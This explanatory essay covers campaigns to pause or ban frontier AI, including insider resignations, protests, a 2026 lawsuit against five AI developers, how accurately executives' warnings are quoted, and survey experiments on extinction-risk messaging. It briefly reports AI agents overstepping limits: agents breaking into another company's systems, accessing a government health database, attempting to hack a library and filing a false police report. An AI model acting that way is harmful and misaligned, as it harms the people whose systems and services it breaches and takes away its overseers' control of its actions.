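People who take the danger seriously disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon left the industry, and Hubinger agreed with his warning but stayed at Anthropic. Common Dreams reported that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also supported Coxon. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other companies because he feared the power AI companies were accumulating. Jason Wolfe, still a researcher at OpenAI, called the pace "frankly terrifying" but did not think any single company or country could solve the problem.

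Resigning deprives a company of a skilled worker and can draw attention to the danger. Staying gives an employee some influence and access to information that outsiders lack. The usual defence of staying is that somebody less concerned would take the job. This defence has the same weakness as the companies' argument about rivals, because it is convincing only if the employee's concern changes what the company does.

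The type of work matters as well. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so his departure might slow the race slightly. Hubinger works on making them safe, so the race might continue with less protection if he left. Each could be right about his own job. But people in similar positions can reach different conclusions, since Turner was also paid to think about preventing a catastrophe and he left.

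### Are company insiders allies or opponents?

PauseAI applauds OpenAI for acknowledging the risk of extinction but rejects its strategy. ControlAI promotes the endorsement of Steven Adler, who spent four years on OpenAI's safety team and says AI companies are not on track to solve critical safety problems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also supports ControlAI, which lists him as an adviser to Musk's company xAI. MIRI's Malo Bourgon said he tries not to guess what motivates the heads of AI companies when asked about it on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

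Stop AI accuses OpenAI of "knowingly risking everyone's lives" and wants governments to shut the company down. It also wants a new federal agency whose members must already believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible. This requirement would exclude nearly everyone at the AI companies and many of their critics. It also fits badly with a democratic decision, since officials chosen for that belief could hardly give the public a neutral account of the evidence.

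Karpf argues that company leaders should not write the rules for their own industry, whether or not they are sincere. Campaigners can accept that and still use insiders' statements as evidence.

### Is extinction the right focus?

Campaigners face critics who call extinction a distraction, and also voters who worry more about familiar harms. PauseAI starts one of its campaigns with jobs and presents extinction as part of the same race. It plans to work with unions, parents' associations and creative workers. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause, arguing that even a 5% chance of a bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or a ruinous cyberattack is too great.

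A broad campaign can attract more people, but they may not want the same thing. A union might drop its support for a pause if a company guaranteed its members' jobs. Stop AI's broad list of demands includes a ban on all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a right for members of a profession to vote to keep AI tools out of it. A voter who fears extinction but likes using a chatbot would have to accept those demands to support the campaign.

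The groups also disagree about how much AI to stop. PauseAI says that almost all existing AI would remain legal. Stop AI wants to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, and eventually to prohibit any neural network trained with more than 10¹² operations. A modern phone can do that many operations in about a second, so the limit would cover nearly every neural network in use. Stop AI accepts that imposing the limit quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, but considers such a collapse better than extinction.

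### Against any pause

People reject a pause altogether for different reasons. LeCun rejects the campaigners' premise because he thinks the danger is negligible. Amodei thinks the danger is serious, but also that a pause would help authoritarian governments and delay cures.

Others worry that a pause could backfire. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods during it, then train far more capable models as soon as it ended, so society would face a sudden jump instead of gradual progress. A pause that ended only when developers had proved their systems safe would reduce this danger, but it might last for decades and become harder to enforce as computing got cheaper.

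Enforcing a ban could also be dangerous. Stop AI wants governments to track computer hardware as they track the materials for nuclear weapons, which would give governments considerable power over who may use it. ControlAI warns that some experts already contemplate cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers to stop a rival from building superintelligence first, and presents this as a reason to agree on a ban before the race gets that far. But countries might need to threaten the same attacks to deter anyone from breaking the ban, so a person could accept all the campaigners' arguments about consent and still fear that a worldwide halt would lead to war.

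## How do campaigners take the companies' own words to the public?

Campaigners repeat company leaders' warnings in places where somebody has to respond to them, such as legislators' offices, the street outside a company and, since November 2026, a courtroom. Many of the warnings first appeared on blogs, at technology conferences or in documents for investors, where the audience did not have to act on them.

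A Senate hearing in May 2023 showed that quoting an executive's own warning can work but can also easily fail. Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman a warning about superhuman machine intelligence from Altman's 2015 blog. But Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman said that the technology could "go quite wrong" only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear.

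### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional ban, on October 22, 2025. Its short preamble says that many leading AI companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence within about a decade, and lists extinction among the possible results. This is a fair description of OpenAI and Meta, which use the word themselves, but Anthropic usually writes about "powerful AI" instead.

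The first signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement, which said the risk of extinction should be a priority, but they did not sign this one, which called for a ban on a product their companies are developing.

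The institute had counted more than 100,000 signatures on the statement by the end of 2025, about three times as many as on the 2023 letter. Signing online takes a few seconds, so the total is a poor measure of how many people would do more. The range of well-known signatories is better evidence of the statement's reach, because few other causes have attracted both Bannon and Rice.

The Future of Life Institute released its survey of Americans three days before the statement. It contrasted the 5% who wanted development as fast as possible with companies that "openly declare they are 'racing'" to build such systems. The institute named five companies but did not identify who had said "racing", so readers could not tell whether the speaker was boasting or complaining.

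### Legislators and candidates

ControlAI takes the companies' warnings to politicians in meetings. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser there, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies since late 2024, and that very few were up to date on the risks. ControlAI then asks politicians to support a public statement. The statement begins with the fact that heads of leading AI companies have said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, a measure the governing Labour Party promised before the 2024 election.

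The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. They make up roughly 6% of the members of both Houses of Parliament and the three devolved legislatures. Anyone can check the signatures because the names are public, but the number of briefings is ControlAI's own figure. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of that year.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders used the warnings of September 2026 to promote his bill with Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams, Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could endanger humanity's future. This is accurate, though Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had also written that "the risk from present models is low". Common Dreams included that caveat, which matters to voters deciding whether to worry about today's chatbots or their successors.

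Quoting insiders can lend authority to policies they never proposed. William Lawrence, a House candidate in Michigan, repeated Jacob Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" in a campaign video two days after Coxon resigned. Lawrence also demanded a pause on building data centers. Coxon had not asked for one, but many of Lawrence's voters already opposed the construction.

### Protests and hunger strikes

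In June 2025, about 60 supporters of PauseAI held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing a safety report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI organised. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Because the campaigners cited a company's promise rather than a prediction, outsiders could judge the dispute more easily.

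Hunger strikers appealed directly to AI company leaders that September. Guido Reichstadter went about 30 days without food outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted Amodei to stop the race, and told The Verge about a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. In London, Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind for about a week and Denys Sheremet for just over two weeks. They asked Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if every other major developer did.

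Neither company agreed. But in January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. That was close to what the strikers had wanted to hear. There is no evidence that the strike led to his answer, but by then journalists were asking him the question.

Trazzi later organised marches in San Francisco under the name "Stop the AI Race". The first, in March 2026, drew about 200 people. Demonstrators marched again on July 11, and two months later NPR used a photograph of them to illustrate its report *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026). Many more people must have seen the photograph than saw the march.

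Stop AI deliberately breaks the law and has tried to use the resulting trials to make its case. In November 2025, an investigator for the San Francisco public defender walked onto a stage where Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena. The public defender represented Stop AI members who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's office, and the group wanted a jury to hear about the risk of extinction. Police later arrested five people at a protest against Anthropic's planned share sale in November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

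Blockades may reduce support for the movement. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people were less likely to support a movement after learning of extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, even when they shared its aims. In later work, Willer and others found that a radical group can make a moderate one in the same movement look more reasonable. PauseAI, which keeps its own protests legal, might therefore benefit from Stop AI's tactics, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart.

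### Threats and violence

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after learning of a possible threat from a man who had helped found Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to its money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It expelled him and told the police it feared for people working at AI companies.

In April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no role in the group.

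Critics blame such incidents on the campaigners' language, since a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone may think violence is justified. But the campaigners did not invent this language, and company leaders use similar language themselves. An attack on one executive would not stop his company or its competitors, and it would make a political agreement to stop harder to reach. Campaigners have reason to repeat this argument against violence as often as they repeat their warnings.

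### Books, films and advertising

The campaign's best-known book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025. It opens with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, so readers soon learn that the heads of the leading companies had acknowledged the danger. Those leaders had signed a statement about a risk, and the rest of the book goes much further, to the prediction in its title.

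In the documentary *The AI Doc*, released in American cinemas in March 2026, one of the directors, who was about to become a father, asks Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and their critics whether his child will have a future. The film also features optimists, so it is less one-sided than a campaign advertisement. Filmed interviews also preserve a speaker's tone and hesitation, which are lost in a quotation.

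ControlAI has paid YouTube creators to explain the risk and send viewers to a form for contacting their representatives. The group can count the messages sent through the form, which is a better measure of effect than views, though neither count measures whether viewers changed their opinions.

Other campaigners contrast the companies' warnings with their lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other firms warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The consumer group Public Citizen responded with a statement, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, which accuses them of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time.

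### The lawsuit of November 12, 2026

Four nonprofits have since sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking the court to act on the warnings. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team.

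Their case, set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), uses a California statute that lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
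- building superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most intellectual tasks)
- using or releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- using or releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- using or releasing systems that could escape their developers' control

No statute plainly forbids the second of these, so the plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. This old legal idea covers harm to a community's health or its use of property, such as harm from factory smoke.

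The leaders' warnings help the plaintiffs by suggesting that the companies knew of the danger and carried on, and by making it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. After summarising the warnings, the plaintiffs write, "Defendants are not wrong." Courts usually don't accept statements made outside court as proof that what was said is true, but they make an exception for a party's own statements. That exception may not cover every remark the complaint quotes. Altman made two of them in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so a judge might not treat them as OpenAI's.

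The plaintiffs cite actual incidents as well as predictions. They start with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. They add reports that AI agents had tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The nonprofits want the court to impose two prohibitions, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, and EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The companies could not develop or deploy anything more capable than their best systems as of November 12, 2026, and could not let AI conduct or direct research into more capable AI on its own. Existing products could stay in use. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s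 Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) describes the freeze as lasting until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place, so it would be a pause rather than a permanent ban.

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after the filing, no defendant had answered in court and no judge had ruled.

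One obstacle for the plaintiffs is that private groups can use the statute only if they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this may be the easiest obstacle to overcome. A harder one is that California courts have declined to decide some cases under this law because doing so would have meant setting complex economic policy, and whether to halt the development of advanced AI is a major question of that kind.

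Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but the case for this injunction much weaker. He objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it, when regulators allow aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly. The comparison is imperfect, because regulators test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them, and nobody has to approve a new AI model in the same way. A judge would also need to decide what "more capable" means, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed within a month of the filing about how to measure that.

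### Other suits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI three days later and announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026). He relied on the same statute but used the company's words in nearly the opposite way. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General), he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models without proper oversight. The statements he uses against the company are its reassurances that it ran such tests under strict control.

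Bonta's case looks easier to win because it concerns an attack that has already happened, and the attorney general does not have to show that the state lost money. But it is about one company's negligence, and OpenAI could settle it by improving its security without slowing down.

Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The company later said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards, Claims Journal reported. That is the most concrete result to follow any of these lawsuits so far, though the request may not have caused the pause. OpenAI's spokesperson also asked for rules covering the whole industry and "not just one company". The nonprofits' suit names five developers, which partly answers that objection, but a California injunction against them would not stop their Chinese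 competitors.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. They also want to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that such models share human values. OpenAI is also a defendant in another lawsuit, which accuses it, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Bot Mutiny.

### How accurate are the quotations?

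Most of the leaders' words in the nonprofits' complaint are genuine, but several lost context on the way to court:

| Speaker | As the plaintiffs use it | What the original adds |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, blog, 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Nothing that changes the meaning |
| Altman, conference, 2015 | He "announced" that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" | It was a quip on stage |
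| Altman, The New Yorker, 2016 | He prepares for survival because AI might attack | He also named a synthetic virus and nuclear war |
| Musk, Fox News, 2023 | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | "However small one may regard that probability", though he called it "non-trivial" |
| Amodei, interview, 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | A 75% chance that they go well |
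| Anthropic, securities filing, November 2026 | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, as disclosed "just this week" | The October version already contained this warning |

The New Yorker quotation is the most misleading. Altman was describing several ways the world might end, and he mentioned the virus first. The plaintiffs left out the others and so presented his general habit of preparing for disaster as evidence that he feared his own product.

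They also write that Amodei's 25% "includes the potential for a large-scale biological attack", but they cite a news report from July 2023, two years before he gave the figure. He may well have had such an attack in mind, but the two sources don't show it. Leaving out the 75% matters less, because readers can work it out themselves and a one-in-four chance of disaster is alarming either way.

The plaintiffs' boldest claim is that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human. Amodei's estimate also covers milder disasters. Hubinger's estimate is specifically about extinction, but it was his own, not Anthropic's.

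Campaigners can also exaggerate what the public thinks. Public Citizen published an article headlined "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately", although support for a halt depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. The group's announcement of the lawsuit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), has a more restrained headline and mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

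## Does hearing about extinction risk change people's views?

People who read or hear about extinction risk from AI usually rate that risk somewhat higher immediately afterwards. The evidence that hearing about it makes them want a pause is much weaker. None of the researchers described below surveyed the same people again weeks later to see whether the change in their views lasted. The largest experiments found no consistent sign that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does today.

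### Why an experiment is better evidence than a poll

The surveys in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* show that people who fear AI also tend to support strict rules for it. Fear may cause that support, or distrust of big companies may cause both. If distrust causes both, making other people afraid of AI might not increase their support for rules.

A survey experiment can tell these explanations apart. Researchers decide at random who reads a warning and who doesn't, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the warning must be the cause.

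Here is an example with invented numbers. A group of 1,000 people read a warning, and a control group of 1,000 do not. Afterwards 46% of those who read it support a pause, compared with 40% of the control group. The effect is 6 points, and its 95% interval is:

0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54/1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60/1,000) ≈ 0.06 ± 0.043

The warning probably raised support by 1.7 to 10.3 points. Even with 2,000 people, the researchers could not tell whether the effect was trivial or large.

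Many studies of extinction risk have no control group and ask people the same question before and after showing them some material. If only an hour passes, outside events can hardly explain a change. The bigger problem is that people can guess what the researchers hope to find, and may adjust their second answer to seem attentive or polite. That can happen in a randomised experiment too, but answering the same question twice makes the purpose much more obvious.

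### Does it raise the perceived risk?

The best evidence comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited Americans and Britons through Prolific, a pool of paid participants, between February and June 2024. Some people saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. Others saw five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across groups.

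The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale of 1 to 5 in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. These increases are small, about 7% and 6% of the scale's length, but people read only five short headlines.

The result was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi used a scale of 1 to 10. The rise was 0.31 points, and it was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

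They noticed after the first experiment that their capability question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Reading the headlines could make someone more convinced that AI is able to kill everyone without making them think it more likely to happen.

Longer material seems to have a larger effect, although the studies that used it had no control groups. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, ran its first test in December 2022. Georgiadis describes it in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. In the test, 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands each read an article or watched a video about the risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose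 from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Georgiadis also asked people to name the three most likely causes of extinction, and 40% either added AI to their list or moved it up. That figure is less useful because it doesn't subtract the people who moved AI down. People who answer a question twice often change their answers a little for no reason, and half of those changes would have looked like persuasion.

The group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023, using seven news items. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, the average estimate rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

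An event at Harvard University in March 2026 had a similar effect. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

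The median estimate rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. Attendees chose among seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another, and a few people crossing the boundary between ranges were enough to move it. Most attendees (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 33% gave a higher answer the second time and 7% gave a lower one.

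The participants differed from the general public. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked about the same statement in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares also told participants to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

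At Harvard, the people who had heard least about the subject raised their estimates most. Estimates rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, by 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Newcomers had more to learn, but they may also have been quicker to defer to a confident speaker.

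In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) also found no significant change in beliefs when 111 AI experts rated statements about the risk before and after a short reading. One expert told him that the current approach to AI "does not lead to general AI at all", and a few pages on safety would not resolve that disagreement.

| Study | Design | People | Material | Change in perceived risk |
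|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, 2024 | Randomised, with a control group | 7,800 Americans in the two experiments with this question | Five headlines | +0.25 and +0.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Georgiadis, 2022 | Before and after | 500 Americans and Dutch | An article or video | +6.8 points in the estimated chance of extinction |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | Before and after | 350 Americans | An article or video | +4 to +11 points |
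| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Before and after | 89 attendees | A talk, a discussion and questions | +6 points, including disempowerment |
| Field, published 2025 | Before and after | 111 AI experts | A short reading | No significant change |

### Does it raise support for a pause or regulation?

Someone who comes to think extinction is more likely won't necessarily want a pause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning convinces 10% of its readers that extinction is likely, and that being convinced makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to support a pause. Support among all readers would then rise by only 2 points. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would probably miss a change that small.

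No randomised experiment has clearly shown that hearing about extinction risk changes people's views. In YouGov's 2023 wording test, mentioning technology leaders' fears raised support for a six-month pause by four points, a difference that could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible development, but their article focused mainly on perceived risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that a prompt about AI's long-term effects made no significant difference to officials' views.

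The largest figures come from asking people how much their own views changed. In a pilot study by Wilson, after people read about catastrophic risks for about three minutes, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation, and 32% said much more supportive. But people are poor judges of how much their views have changed. Asking whether a text made them more supportive is also a leading question, and those who already wanted regulation can say yes just to express agreement. The campaigners behind the chatbot described in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* also rely on users' own ratings, and those users chose to talk to it.

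Regulation may already be too popular for a warning to add much support. The research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of liberal and conservative Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that people supported six specific measures, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. At Harvard, the share who called extinction risk a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Support for a pause has much more room to grow, which makes it a better test of whether warnings matter. Only 21% to 30% of Americans chose a halt when pollsters offered a milder option.

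Campaigners also want people to act, and warning of extinction may be a poor way to persuade them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. They tested 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw four at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and extinction came last overall.

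Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. Those explanations are plausible, but the message test could not confirm them. It measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed their minds, and a theme that ranks last of six can still persuade some people. The test also relied on people's predictions of their own behaviour, and the researchers want more public pressure for AI rules.

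How a danger is described may matter as much as the danger itself. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) asked 2,004 British adults to choose the most important drawback of AI. The most common choice, at 24%, was that AI is developing faster than the rules and may do large-scale or irreversible harm in ways nobody can predict. Only 15% chose the loss of middle-income jobs. The most common choice could easily include extinction, but it did not use the word.

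An advocate's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, argues that the prospect of everyone dying leaves people feeling powerless, with nobody to rescue. The essay cites polling by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. However, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at that foundation, describe the same kind of concern as steady at around 60%. The essay also concedes that ControlAI has had success talking about extinction with British parliamentarians. A politician in a private meeting can ask questions and act on the answers, which most people reading a headline cannot.

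Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to this kind of testing altogether. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses his respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but not for organisations that search for whatever message will turn the public against AI. His complaint is fair when campaigners fear one thing and talk about another. But companies can buy the same service. Teneo, a consultancy, randomly assigned people to see different arguments for AI. Only one, a promise of shorter waits and better care in the National Health Service, had a measurable effect, raising support from 45% to 56%. The best result among several is usually partly luck, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, a warning that works in a survey may do much less once people have also heard that AI could improve their health care.

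### Does it crowd out concern about present harms?

Critics have long said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues from basic risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion distracts people.

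Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines distract people from immediate risks, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who saw these headlines rated AI's capability to cause such harm 0.18 points higher on the five-point scale than the control group did, whereas distraction should have lowered their ratings. Perhaps learning that AI might cause human extinction also makes it easier to believe that AI might cause lesser harms, such as spreading misinformation.

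One result did suggest that extinction risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment, which was larger, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance.

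The experiments found no evidence of distraction, and they were large enough to detect all but a very small effect. Rough 95% intervals for the third experiment, calculated from the published effects and significance levels, make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale improbable. This holds for people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, the likelihood of those harms and their impact. So brief exposure to extinction news reduces concern about present harms very slightly, if at all.

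People can worry about both extinction risk and AI's documented harms, but newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments count against the idea that hearing about extinction risk distracts individuals from those harms, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

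Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts institutions would have to prove several claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether supposed effects such as extra hype and investment occurred, whether talk of extinction caused them, and whether they pull attention from present harms. It casts particular doubt on the second claim, since ChatGPT's release could have caused both the investment and the alarm. A better test would track spending or news coverage over time to see whether work on bias or privacy shrinks when work on extinction grows.

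Gilardi concluded from his results that public debate about AI's present harms and future risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'", as he told the University of Zurich. Campaigners also have a practical reason to discuss both. The script that worked best for Engagious began with jobs, children and privacy and turned to the threat to humanity only later, so the present harms helped make the future one believable.

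### Does the effect last?

Nobody knows whether these changes in opinion last, because all of these researchers measured opinions within minutes or hours of people hearing about the risk. Georgiadis did not check whether the effect in her study lasted, but she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects tended to persist. If this means that effects shrink to half their size, the average estimate of extinction risk in her study would have fallen from 20.3% to about 17%, still above the original 13.5%.

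Experiments may also overstate how much a warning changes people's views in everyday life. Survey participants have to look at the warning, and they answer questions before anything else competes for their attention. Velez and Nikolovski (2026) make this criticism of experiments in which participants have a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they tested subtler persuasion over eight weeks of chatbot use and found little effect on political views.

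Their result may not apply to views on extinction risk. People hold firmer opinions about politics than about superintelligence, and a hidden nudge from a chatbot is very different from a public warning that friends and journalists keep discussing. Repeating a warning could make its effect last, or people could get used to it. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people again after a month or more, preferably in a survey that seems unrelated to the first.

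### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No randomised experiment appears to have tested whether learning that AI companies acknowledge the extinction risk changes people's views. Warnings from company leaders might be especially persuasive, or especially easy to dismiss as marketing.

Engagious came closest to testing this. In July 2026 it told its groups to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August it instead told participants about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most had never heard the story, and after hearing it participants no longer found the danger far-fetched. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators", so greater worry did not always bring confidence in government.

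A real incident may well persuade people better than an executive's opinion. But Engagious ran small discussion groups rather than an experiment, and other changes it made to the script between rounds could also have helped. For instance, it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction.

There is little evidence on other messengers. In the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 test, 52% of people who read an item from The Economist moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more effective. But the items also differed in content, and only 50 people saw each one. Two articles in TIME raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points and about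 4 points, a difference that trust in the magazine cannot explain.

Agreement among experts can also be persuasive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI. Experts do not agree on the risk of extinction, with estimates ranging from below 0.01% to above 90%. An honest message would have to include that disagreement, which might reassure some people and alarm others.

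A proper test of the companies' admissions would assign people at random to one of five groups:

- The control group reads an article of the same length about something else.
- One group reads an explanation of how superintelligence could cause extinction, with no named source.
- One group reads the same explanation from university scientists.
- One group reads it from the heads of the companies building the technology.
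- One group reads the company leaders' version followed by a critic's reply that the danger is negligible and the warnings are marketing.

Comparing the company leaders with the scientists would show whether it matters that the warning comes from the people creating the risk. The critic's reply would show how much of the effect remains after people hear a counterargument. All participants would then estimate the chance of extinction within a stated period, rate several present harms, and choose among a pause, a slowdown, mandatory standards and no new rules. The researchers could also offer participants a chance to write to their representative, which people are less likely to do out of politeness than tick a box. They would repeat the questions a month later.

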